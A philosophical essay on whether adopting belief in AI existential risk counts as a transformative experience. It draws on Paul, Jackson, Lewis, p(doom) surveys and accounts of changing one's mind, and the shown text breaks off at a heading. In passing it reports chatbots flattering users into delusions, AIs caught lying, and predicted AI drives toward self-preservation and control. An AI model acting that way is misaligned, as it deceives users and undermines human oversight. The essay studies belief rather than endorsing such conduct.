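# Is Coming to Believe in AI Existential Risk a Transformative Experience?

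## What are the two kinds of transformation, and what is an AI risk worldview?

A transformative experience, as the philosopher L. A. Paul defines it, changes a person in two ways. It teaches them something they could only learn by going through it, and it alters what they most care about or who they take themselves to be. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Since Paul's book *Transformative Experience* appeared in 2014, philosophers have asked whether religious conversion, war, bereavement, emigration and falling in love also fit the definition.

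A newer candidate for a transformative experience is coming to believe that advanced AI may well end or permanently disempower humanity. Some people who believe this reorganise their lives around it. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Many others agree that AI might destroy humanity as casually as they might agree that interest rates will rise, and apparently don't change. Whether the belief is true is a separate question, since a false belief can change a life as much as a true one.

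### Durian, Mary and the first child

In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) gives strict definitions of both kinds. An experience is epistemically transformative for someone when it is of a kind new to them and they can learn what it is like only by having it. It is personally transformative when it changes one of their core preferences or how they define the kind of person they are. An experience must do both to count as transformative in the full sense.

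In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk for the website Edge, Paul imagines a visitor to Thailand choosing for breakfast between ripe pineapple, which the visitor knows and likes, and durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that people either love or can't stand to be near. Descriptions such as "eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer" don't help much. After one mouthful, the visitor knows how durian tastes and whether they like it, and can imagine eating it again. This new knowledge makes the experience an epistemic transformation, but the visitor's career, friendships and ambitions stay the same.

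The durian example draws on a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) describes Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black and white room, through a black and white monitor. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky, including which wavelengths reach the retina, how the nervous system responds, and how this leads someone to say "the sky is blue". Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something when she leaves the room and sees colour for the first time. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that some information is not physical, and that physicalism, the doctrine that all information is physical, is false.

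Jackson gave up that conclusion in the late 1990s and now defends physicalism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. Paul's theory does not depend on that dispute. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, leaves open whether Mary gains a new fact, a new ability, or an old fact under a new guise. The theory requires only that Mary could not have got it from her books, a point David Lewis had made about Vegemite. Paul adds that before leaving the room, Mary cannot tell whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Because she does not know what seeing red is like, she also does not know how much she will value seeing it.

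Paul uses having a first child as an example of both kinds of transformation together. She argues in the 2015 paper that prospective parents, who have never held their own newborn, can't learn what having a child is like from babysitting, nieces or other people's accounts of parenthood, because these are too unlike the real thing. Having a child may also change how much they care about work and how much they love their partner or their cat. Paul claims that the experience is personally transformative for most people but not all. Because it is new in kind, nobody can tell beforehand whether it will transform them in this way.

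Whether an experience is epistemically transformative can also vary from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an objection by the philosopher Harman that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling does have evidence about what parenthood is like. Paul replied that such a person may already have had the relevant new experience, so parenthood is no longer transformative for them. The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any parent who was not surprised can be said to have had the relevant experience earlier. Similarly, coming to believe in AI existential risk may be transformative for some believers and not for others.

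Accounts also differ on how the epistemic and personal changes are related. In Paul's précis, the epistemic change causes the personal one. Once new parents know what having a child is like, they discover things that change their values. The Stanford entry allows that the two changes might occur together without one causing the other, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists their order among the questions psychologists have yet to settle. This unsettled relationship is a problem in cases where a person's goals plainly change but no new kind of experience seems to explain it.

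Paul's interest in transformative experience comes from decision theory. On the standard account, a person choosing between acts multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each act, and takes the act with the highest total: EV(A) = Σ p(o | A) × v(o). An even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 has an expected value of 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50, so taking the bet is better than not betting. A diner who has never tasted durian has no v to put in. More cautious rules, such as picking the act with the least bad worst outcome, need values too. Parenthood adds another problem, because having a child may change the person's values, and it is unclear whether the earlier or later ones should count. Paul illustrates this in *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book, where friends who have already been bitten all recommend it, but they now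 have the preferences of vampires. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can estimate the value of experiences they haven't had. They give the example of a mystery box that everyone who looks inside enjoys, though nobody can describe the contents. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that someone who looks for that reason is no longer choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like for them, which is how people want to choose whether to have children.

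People seldom decide to become convinced of something, so the decision problem may rarely arise for AI risk in this form. Becoming convinced can still count as a transformative experience, because Paul says explicitly that not all transformative experiences are chosen.

### Two views of what AI is

Belief in AI existential risk usually comes as part of a worldview. In the essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, the journalist Sigal Samuel describes a worldview as a set of interlocking parts that form one story about the world: foundational assumptions, evidence and methods for interpreting it, ways of making predictions, and values. Samuel warns that the story can look more plausible from outside than it is, because the other parts make a faulty assumption or hidden value hard to spot. Despite having philosophical training, Samuel found it hard to entertain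 the two main stories about AI at the same time.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is the starkest statement of the AI risk worldview. "We do not mean that as hyperbole," they write, in a line quoted by Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. As Samuel sets out their assumptions, engineers who make a television understand its parts, but those who make a large language model feed it enormous quantities of text until it can predict and solve things, and nobody understands how the resulting numbers do so. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown rather than built. They infer that nobody can reliably give such a system the goals they want it to have.

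People with this worldview then interpret evidence in light of that assumption. Chatbots have flattered some users into delusions, although nobody trained them to do that and companies then tried to train it out of them. To people with this worldview, these episodes are small, early instances of the general inability to steer AI. Their prediction is about superintelligence, an AI smarter than humanity collectively, and it does not assume that the AI would be malicious. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* repeats a comparison Yudkowsky made in an interview with Ezra Klein, to builders who put a skyscraper where there was an ant heap but have nothing against ants.

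The values are less obvious than the prediction. Yudkowsky began by wanting to hasten superintelligence. According to Samuel, he still thinks aligning it with human values is possible in principle, and still wants it eventually, because it could help humanity settle other solar systems before the sun dies. His opposition therefore doesn't come from a general dislike of machines. On this view, extinction is so terrible largely because humanity would lose a vast future, and a reader could accept every technical step of the argument while caring less about settling the galaxies. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that all efforts to build superintelligence should stop, and that data centres should be bombed if necessary.

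Most people who take the danger seriously are less certain than this, and they don't all draw the same practical conclusion. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the researcher Paul Christiano wrote in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Evan Hubinger believes that AI could kill everyone, and he leads alignment science at Anthropic, a company that builds AI.

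The rival view is that AI is a normal technology. Its best-known statement is the paper "AI as Normal Technology" by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which Prospect magazine contrasted with the fears of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In Samuel's outline, people who hold this view expect AI to matter in the way electricity and the internet did. They think societies can adapt to it as they adapted to those, with safety research and sensible regulation, and avoid extinction or anything like it. Someone who starts from this view can accept the same reports of flattering chatbots but see a defective product, which testing and regulation exist to catch. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that developers were catching their AIs lying and were pretty sure the AIs knew it. That, too, could be seen as a symptom of a deeper danger or as a product fault, depending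 on what the listener already assumed about where the technology is heading.

### How far apart people are

People usually express their disagreement about AI risk as p(doom), a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction. A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that someone assigns to a claim. Yudkowsky has said 99.5 percent. Soares told Samuel "above 95 percent" and objected to the word "risk" as too mild. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Hubinger's figure is above 10 percent within a decade, as quoted in Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). At the bottom of the range, Newport gives no number but holds in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing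 It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI.

These numbers measure different things. Samuel reports Yudkowsky's and Soares's figures for the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, while Turner's and Hubinger's figures cover the next ten years. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal (0.95) but sees only a one in ten chance that anybody builds it this decade. Leaving aside other routes to extinction, their ten-year credence is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5 percent. Someone who is nearly sure it will arrive this decade (0.9) but sees a one in ten chance that it kills everyone has a credence of 9 percent. These two people have almost the same p(doom) but disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it would be, so p(doom) tells you rather little about someone's worldview. Newport could even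 accept Yudkowsky's conditional claim without being alarmed.

Shendruk objects more bluntly that no data support the figures and that their precision makes them seem more authoritative than they are. This is a good objection to treating p(doom) as a forecast. It matters less to whether a person has changed, because Hubinger's 10 percent is decent evidence of what Hubinger thinks even if it is poor evidence of what AI will do.

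Strong fears about AI are common among the public, at least in polls. In October 2025 YouGov, polling 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, found that 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought AI likely to escape human control. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that by September 2026, after warnings from inside the industry, about two-thirds of respondents to another American poll saw a moderate risk. These answers are hard to compare, since one respondent may mean 15 percent by "somewhat likely" and another 60. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A cautious person might hold that policy preference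 while giving AI a two percent chance of destroying humanity.

### What would the experience be?

Paul's categories apply to experiences, which a person undergoes, whereas adopting a view is a change of mind. The word "epistemic" makes the two easy to confuse. The Stanford entry notes the temptation to call changes of belief epistemically transformative because they change a person's epistemic state. Reading a train timetable would qualify in that loose sense, but not in Paul's. Her argument needs a premise that *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* writes as a schema: a person can know what it is like to Φ only if they have Φ-ed. Φ must stand for something a person does or undergoes, so the claim "there is a 30 percent chance of extinction" cannot take its place.

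The entry's example of a transformative change of belief is Saul, who became the Apostle Paul after a conversion that began with an event on the road to Damascus. He gained new beliefs, but the entry counts the conversion as transformative because it changed how he lived and who he was. People who come to fear AI have no single equivalent of this conversion. There are at least four candidates, and they differ a good deal.

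The plainest case is reading an argument. Samuel reports feeling pulled along by Yudkowsky and Soares's book while reading it, so reading is certainly an experience. But an argument consists of descriptions, and Mary already had plenty of those. In the précis, Paul does mention reading a new kind of book, but as an example of a trivial new experience that one can try and drop.

Using a capable system looks more like Mary's first sight of red, because the user experiences the system directly. A person might read for years that machines can reason and still be unprepared to watch one do their own job. But 85 percent of chatbot users in the YouGov poll found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, so contact with AI is commonplace and evidently need not change a person's life much. If using AI is the transformative experience, it must be a particular kind of use, or use by someone already primed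 to see it a certain way.

A third candidate is the moment when the danger comes to feel real. SmarterArticles describes a reader who learns that a senior safety researcher puts the odds of human extinction within ten years above one in ten, perhaps mentions it to someone nearby, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. The article presents this sequence as typical of the majority in the poll, and raises the question of what such a belief does to the people who hold it. Their behaviour alone can't settle that. Someone might feel real dread and still draft the email, since refusing to would save nobody, and someone else might have ticked "somewhat likely" without holding much of a belief at all. Still, most people know the difference between accepting that they will die and suddenly feeling it one night, and there could be a similar difference between accepting that AI is dangerous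 and feeling that it is.

The last candidate, joining a community, resembles Paul's own examples of emigrating, going to college, entering the military and becoming a lawyer. Some of the people whom Yudkowsky persuaded went to work in the major AI labs in the hope of making them safer, which means new colleagues, a new vocabulary and a new idea of what good work is. Carel and Kidd (2020), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformative experiences build up gradually over long periods. Paul treats love in the same way, as a series of small steps that add up to something nobody could have imagined at the start. But a person who takes a new job in a new city among new friends would probably change a good deal even if the job had nothing to do with AI, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of the change to their beliefs about AI.

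Often one person goes through several of these, and in no fixed order. Whatever the route, four things about them might be different at the end of it, and any of the four could change while the others stay as they were:

- Their credence that AI will end or permanently disempower humanity. This can go from 0.01 to 0.5 over a weekend's reading, and by itself it is only a change of belief, however dreadful the belief.
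- Felt realisation, in which something they already believed comes to seem real and moves them. If there is something this is like that no description could have conveyed, it is the likeliest place to find an epistemic transformation.
- Their core preferences, meaning the things they want for their own sake and around which their other wants are organised. Someone who leaves a career in finance for AI safety may have acquired new ones, or may be serving the old wish to see their children grow up in the light of new information.
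- Their self-conception, the traits, roles and commitments by which they understand who they are. Plenty of people think AI could kill everyone without thinking of themselves as someone whose life is about preventing it.

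## Can someone adopt the view by changing a belief and nothing more?

A person's credence can change while everything else about them stays the same. A family that learns its house is on a flood plain worries more and buys insurance, but most people wouldn't call that a transformation. The deflationary answer is that coming to believe in AI existential risk is the same sort of event, though the danger is much worse. "AI may kill everyone" is a claim about the world, and a person can learn the arguments and evidence for and against it by reading.

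Some forecasters already treat the danger this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of experts from May and June 2026 about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Suppose someone accepts both figures and, for simplicity, considers only those two futures. If they give rapid progress a 20 percent chance, their overall credence in a catastrophe is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent. If a run of impressive new models then persuades them that rapid progress has a 70 percent chance, that change of belief about the speed of AI progress raises their credence to 7.6 percent.

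The deflationary answer also gets some support from what the two camps disagree about. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises in debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. It traces the disagreement over existential risk to causal premises, while both sides want AI to benefit humanity. If that is right, someone could switch sides by changing their mind about how AI works and still want the same things as before. I would not rely on this too heavily, since podcast guests are an unrepresentative sample, and Samuel's warning about values hidden inside a worldview applies to them too.

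### Bare belief and being a believer

Religion is a useful comparison because philosophers already distinguish holding a religious belief from being a religious person. In *Transformative Experience and the Problem of Religious Disagreement*, Blanchard and Paul describe someone who moves from bare atheism to bare theism with little or no effect on their other beliefs, practices or values. They give Antony Flew as a possible example. Flew, an English philosopher long known for his atheism, came late in life to accept a deist's God, a creator who does not intervene in the world. Becoming a religious person is a much bigger change, which Blanchard and Paul describe as adopting "a way of being in (and seeing) the world".

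Flew's counterpart in the AI case might be a chemistry teacher who reads a book and concludes that AI has a 30 percent chance of ending humanity. The teacher says so when asked, favours regulation, and goes on teaching chemistry. The religious person's counterpart could give the same estimate, but reads the news in light of the danger, spends evenings with others who see it too, and judges their own work by whether it helps reduce the danger.

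The comparison with Flew fails in one respect, because his God asked nothing of him, whereas someone who believes there is a 30 percent chance that AI will kill their children seems to have reason to do a great deal. One might doubt that anybody could sincerely believe this and carry on as before. But the chemistry teacher could start giving money to safety research simply because they already wanted to see their children grow up.

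In another respect, a bare belief should be easier to acquire in the AI case than in the religious one. Blanchard and Paul point out that religious belief rests partly on particular scriptures or teachers and on private experiences, which others can't repeat and believers sometimes can't describe. The case for AI risk is in print, so a sceptic can read the same book as the convert and check the same test results.

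### New reasons, or old facts in a new light

Blanchard and Paul also distinguish two ways of converting. In the first, someone raised in a secular home might encounter the arguments of natural theology, which try to establish God's existence by reason, for the first time and convert. They rightly judge that they now know more than they did, if only because they know of more reasons to believe. In a transformative conversion, the convert may learn no new facts and instead see "the same old facts" differently. Afterwards they may find it impossible to imagine their way back into their old outlook. Blanchard and Paul compare this with having a child, after which it is hard to recover what life was like before, unlike after seeing a science fiction film.

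Both ways of converting seem possible with AI. A reader who learns that engineers can't explain how a large language model reaches its answers gains a new reason to believe in the risk. Someone else may have known for years that chatbots flatter their users, and later come to see the flattery as an early sign of machines that nobody can control.

Seeing things in a new light isn't enough for a transformation, though. The last page of a detective novel can change how a reader sees every earlier chapter without changing who the reader is. In Blanchard and Paul's account, it matters more whether the convert can still see things from the old view, which gives a rough test. A convert who can explain why AI once looked like a normal technology, and who still finds that explanation somewhat persuasive, has probably changed their mind without coming to find their former self alien.

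### How large can a change of belief be?

A change can be enormous and involve only a person's beliefs. Schwenkler's 2020 essay *Risking Belief*, about whether one should ever avoid arguments that might change one's mind, defines a conversion by four conditions, none of which is about preferences. He focuses on cases where a person's core beliefs are at stake, and adds that a conversion might also alter core preferences. He calls this kind of change doxastic transformation, from the Greek for belief.

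A conversion must change at least one of a person's attitudes, and anyone who comes to fear AI easily meets this condition.

The changed attitude must also be, or essentially involve, a commitment to the world's being a certain way. Schwenkler contrasts commitment with credence, preference and desire. This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because people often state their belief in AI risk as a credence. Someone who moves from 1 percent to 15 percent has not committed themselves to the claim that AI will kill everyone, and still thinks it probably won't. Yudkowsky, who is almost certain of it, has. But someone at 15 percent may be fully committed to a related claim, such as that nobody yet knows how to give a powerful AI the goals its makers intend. A convert can be committed to the premises of the argument, and p(doom) doesn't measure that commitment.

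Schwenkler also requires that the attitude be central to the person's worldview or way of life. Two people with the same credence can differ on this. Coxon left a job at Anthropic with a public warning, while most of the poll respondents who see a moderate risk presumably give it less attention than everyday concerns such as the mortgage. Being central to either a worldview or a way of life is enough. A retired person might revise everything they expect of the economy, politics and the next hundred years, yet spend each day exactly as before. Their belief would meet the condition because it is central to their worldview, even though it hardly affects their way of life.

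Finally, the new attitude must differ considerably from the old one. Percentages are a poor measure of this difference. Someone whose estimate of the risk rises from 0.1 to 5 percent has raised it fiftyfold, yet may still regard AI as a normal technology that carries a small risk. Schwenkler cites the philosopher Bas van Fraassen on scientific revolutions, in which the new theory can look absurd to those who hold the old one. The claim that AI may exterminate us can look absurd in the same way to someone who thinks of AI as the next electricity. Someone who has spent years worrying about engineered pandemics needs a smaller change in attitude to accept that claim.

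A person can meet all four conditions without meeting either of Paul's definitions. A geologist who came to accept in the 1960s that continents move is an example. The belief was central to the geologist's work, had seemed silly to many colleagues, and changed the explanation of mountains and earthquakes. But the geologist learned it from papers and maps that anyone could read, so it was not an epistemic transformation. The geologist also still wanted to understand the Earth and was still a geologist, so it was not a personal transformation either. Nothing in the content of the AI risk worldview prevents someone from changing in the same way, replacing most of their picture of the coming century while keeping their wants and their sense of who they are.

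### One optimist's change of mind

*The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, September 2026) follows this pattern closely. Borretti, who writes software, describes going from optimism and excitement about AI to extreme concern. The essay goes subject by subject through what Borretti used to believe, why, and what changed.

Borretti had reasoned from history that there would probably still be demand for human work after artificial general intelligence (AGI), since automation has eliminated 99 percent of the jobs people did in 1790 and left people richer. That conclusion no longer follows if AI becomes smarter, faster and cheaper than people at everything, in which case people might have nothing to do but live off a universal basic income. A life without work did not bother Borretti, who had enjoyed a spell of unemployment spent reading, coding and seeing friends. But the politics did, because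 a state that doesn't need people's labour has little reason to keep paying them, and people who do no work can't strike.

Borretti had hoped that engineers would solve alignment by experiment, as they solve other problems. Early language models seemed very human and could discuss morality fluently, and their failures were small. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, changed this. Borretti thinks that since about 2024 it has made models more capable but also harder to understand and more often misaligned, much as Yudkowsky had predicted.

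Borretti had assumed without much thought that people would want to stay in charge. Borretti now expects them to hand power over to AIs, partly because companies and countries that do so will outcompete those that don't, and partly because AIs will come to seem better at running things. Much of the evidence came from watching how people already use AI. Borretti read a paper against the use of language models in mathematics and judged that a language model had written it, saw a college professor publicly defend using AI to write papers, and noticed that programmers who used to discuss compilers and logic now talked about prompts. Borretti describes the change as a "slow, gradual accumulation of tiny little grains of evidence" rather than a sudden insight.

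These revisions are largely independent. One could accept the point about strikes and still expect engineers to solve alignment. Together they changed Borretti's outlook a great deal, probably enough to meet Schwenkler's definition, but each revises a belief about the world for reasons that a stranger can assess. Borretti can also still get back into the old outlook, and says the hopeful economic view "may yet be true". Borretti did come to see one thing in a new light, since machine-written prose was at first merely frustrating and only later became evidence that people will give up control. The essay gives no clear sign that Borretti's wants changed, and thinking for oneself seems to have mattered to Borretti all along.

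Borretti wrote the account afterwards to explain the change to readers, and anyone who does that will give reasons. Someone who changed their mind because of friends or fear might write much the same essay. The essay is good evidence that a person can arrive at the view one belief at a time, but weaker evidence that Borretti did so and that nothing else changed along the way.

### What happens when people hear the arguments

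If people come to believe in AI risk mainly by learning reasons, the arguments should move newcomers more than people who already know them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a result of this kind from a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares summarised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

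About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching anonymous surveys before and after. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Respondents picked one of seven probability ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, and the mean, based on the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it, and 54 did not change it.

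| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their answer | Did not change | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining respondent had heard nothing about the subject before. Of the 15 who had heard a little, nine moved by an average of about 20 points, which is one step in the middle of the scale. Their confidence in their answers also rose more than anyone else's, by 0.8 on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole sample. The share of all respondents who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

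This is the pattern we would expect if people were learning reasons, but the study can't rule out many other explanations. It had no control group, so we don't know how the answers would have shifted after an hour on another subject. People answered right before and right after the event, but not again a month later. The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate started at around 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously. They rated their prior knowledge only after the talk, when their idea of what counts as "a little" might have changed. Soares also co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a further sign that people were updating their beliefs, but a skilful speaker with a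 bad argument could also make people more confident. The fall among experts comes from two people.

Reading had much less effect on AI experts in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field surveyed 111 experts, mostly academic researchers, and randomly assigned each one of four short texts. Three warned about the dangers of AI or other technologies, and the fourth, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, served as a baseline. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to distinguish from chance. The readings took less than five minutes, so this is weak evidence that argument in general has little effect, but the study did have a comparison group, which the Harvard study lacked.

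Field also found that the experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent, and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The two groups tended to differ on how soon anyone should build AGI. Experts with the tool view knew less about AI safety research, and 63 percent of the whole sample had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like their own survival.

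Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research more than from disagreement with it. If so, reading might be enough to change some sceptics' minds, which would support the belief-only answer. But the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks had a magnitude of only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The causation may also run the other way, because people who find the danger silly have little reason to study it. And because the survey questioned each expert only once, we can't use it to determine whether someone who moves from one cluster to the other changes all these beliefs at once or one by one, as Borretti apparently did.

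### When the arguments don't work

An older experiment gave people far more time. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of the latter "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of predicting events). *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports that the participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions that would change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours. Over the experiment, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute these changes to the arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential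 risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which four months of discussion left both sides about where they had started.

By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so a person can understand the case for AI risk thoroughly without being convinced by it, whereas nobody can know what durian tastes like without tasting it. But if accepting the view were like learning a bus timetable, 80 hours would surely have been enough.

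Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the gap between the two groups to deeper assumptions. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Both groups expected AI that outperforms humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 90 and 88 percent, so doubts about the technology don't explain the sceptics' position. To join the concerned group, a sceptic would have had to change many beliefs together rather than just one, along with a habit of distrusting long arguments. I still see no reason to think this requires new core preferences or a kind of experience the sceptic has never had.

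The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. The closest thing to a follow-up covers a different panel and a broader question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 for one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. These changes look like ordinary learning from events, but impact on this scale can be good or bad, so a higher rating need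 not mean more fear.

### Credence is most of what anyone has measured

Almost all of these studies asked people how likely something is, or how far they agree with a statement. Vael Gates's interviews are a partial exception. In 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI and discussed the main arguments with them. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates emailed 86 of them five to six months later with two separate yes-or-no questions, asking whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Eighty-two replied, and 51 percent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, while 15 percent reported a new action.

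So many of these researchers changed their beliefs without changing their work. That fits the belief-only answer, though a "lasting effect" could be as slight as remembering that alignment research exists, and some people may have said yes to be polite to the interviewer. The researchers who did act aren't counterexamples either, since people can take up new work to satisfy desires they already had. Gates also thought the interviews might have had more lasting effects on people new to the subject, but found it hard to tell.

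None of these surveys asked people what they most wanted or how they would describe themselves before and after they changed their minds, or whether the danger had come to feel real. In the Harvard lecture hall, someone who ticked 60–80 percent and lay awake that night would look the same in the data as someone who ticked it and went out to dinner. Averages would also hide a rare but large effect. If the talk profoundly changed the life of one listener in fifty, the 89 matched respondents would include one or two such people, and the mean would barely change. To find them, a researcher would have to follow the same people for months or years and ask about much more than probability.

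## Does adopting it teach something that only experience can teach?

If a listener lay awake with dread after the Harvard talk, they may have learned what it is like to feel that everyone might die, which the talk could not have taught them. That would be an epistemic transformation in Paul's sense, provided this kind of dread was new to them. Whether they also understand the danger better than someone who slept soundly, and whether their estimate of it therefore deserves more weight, depends on what people learn when they learn what an experience is like.

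### Knowing what Vegemite tastes like

Paul took the Vegemite example from the American philosopher David Lewis, who was replying to Jackson's argument about Mary. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), Lewis agreed that someone who has never tasted Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, doesn't know what it is like, and that science lessons won't help. But he denied that they lack information. For Lewis, gaining information means ruling out a possibility, as when a traveller learns that the train leaves at nine and so rules out its leaving at ten. He thought tasting Vegemite rules out no possibilities and instead gives the taster abilities. They can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict their own behaviour by imagining situations, such as whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis's later paper *What Experience Teaches* (1988) lists the abilities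 as remembering, imagining and recognising the experience.

Lewis illustrated the idea with an imaginary device that has two separate parts. One part stores the information people give it and reasons from that information. The other makes a template of any pattern the device is shown and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. There is no reason to expect the device to make templates for patterns it has never been shown, however much it has stored about them. It could therefore hold a full description of a pattern and still fail to recognise it. Being shown the pattern would then give it a template, and so an ability, but no new information. Lewis suggested that people might be rather like this. If so, a person who has read every book on AI risk and feels nothing may be missing a template.

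One objection to this account is that knowing how to do something is itself a kind of knowing that something is so. If so, the taster does gain a fact. *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, a chapter in *A Companion to David Lewis*, holds that Lewis can answer this objection. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, suggests that most commentators have misread Lewis because he used the word "information" in a special sense.

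We don't need to settle this for the AI case. Even if the critics are right that Mary learns a fact when she first sees red, that fact is about what seeing red is like, and she can't use it to work out whether the tomato in front of her is poisonous. Similarly, someone who feels dread about AI for the first time might learn a fact about that dread, but they would need more than that to conclude anything about AI.

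### Living with the belief

Someone who comes to believe that AI may well end humanity finds out what ordinary life is like while holding that belief. They pay into a pension they may never draw, or hear a four-year-old announce that she is going to be a vet. After a few months they have all the abilities on Lewis's list. They can recognise the dread when it returns, remember the week when it was worst, and imagine how they would react to another startling model. They could have learned a good deal from other people's descriptions, for example that the dread comes and goes, but they probably would not have gained these abilities that way.

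How much of this is new depends on the person. Someone who grew up expecting nuclear war, or who has lived for years with a cancer that might come back, already knows something similar. In *Transformative experiences* (2015), an online discussion with the psychologist Paul Bloom, L. A. Paul says she focuses on having a first child and agrees that things are less clear with the second and third. Coming to believe in AI risk after already fearing another catastrophe might be like expecting a second child.

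None of this bears on whether the belief is true. Suppose a hospital mixes up two patients' scans and tells a healthy woman that she has six months to live. She learns what it is like to receive a terminal diagnosis just as a dying patient would, and the experience may change her permanently even though the diagnosis is false.

According to probability theory, an observation should change someone's credence in a claim only if they would be more or less likely to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. The odds after an observation E equal the odds before it multiplied by P(E | true) / P(E | false). If a convinced person would feel the same dread whether or not AI was dangerous, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A well-informed person's dread may still suggest to others that the person has learned something alarming, but then others should ask what it was.

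The same reasoning applies to people who take comfort in feeling nothing. Most of us feel as though we'll live for ever.

### Meeting a capable machine

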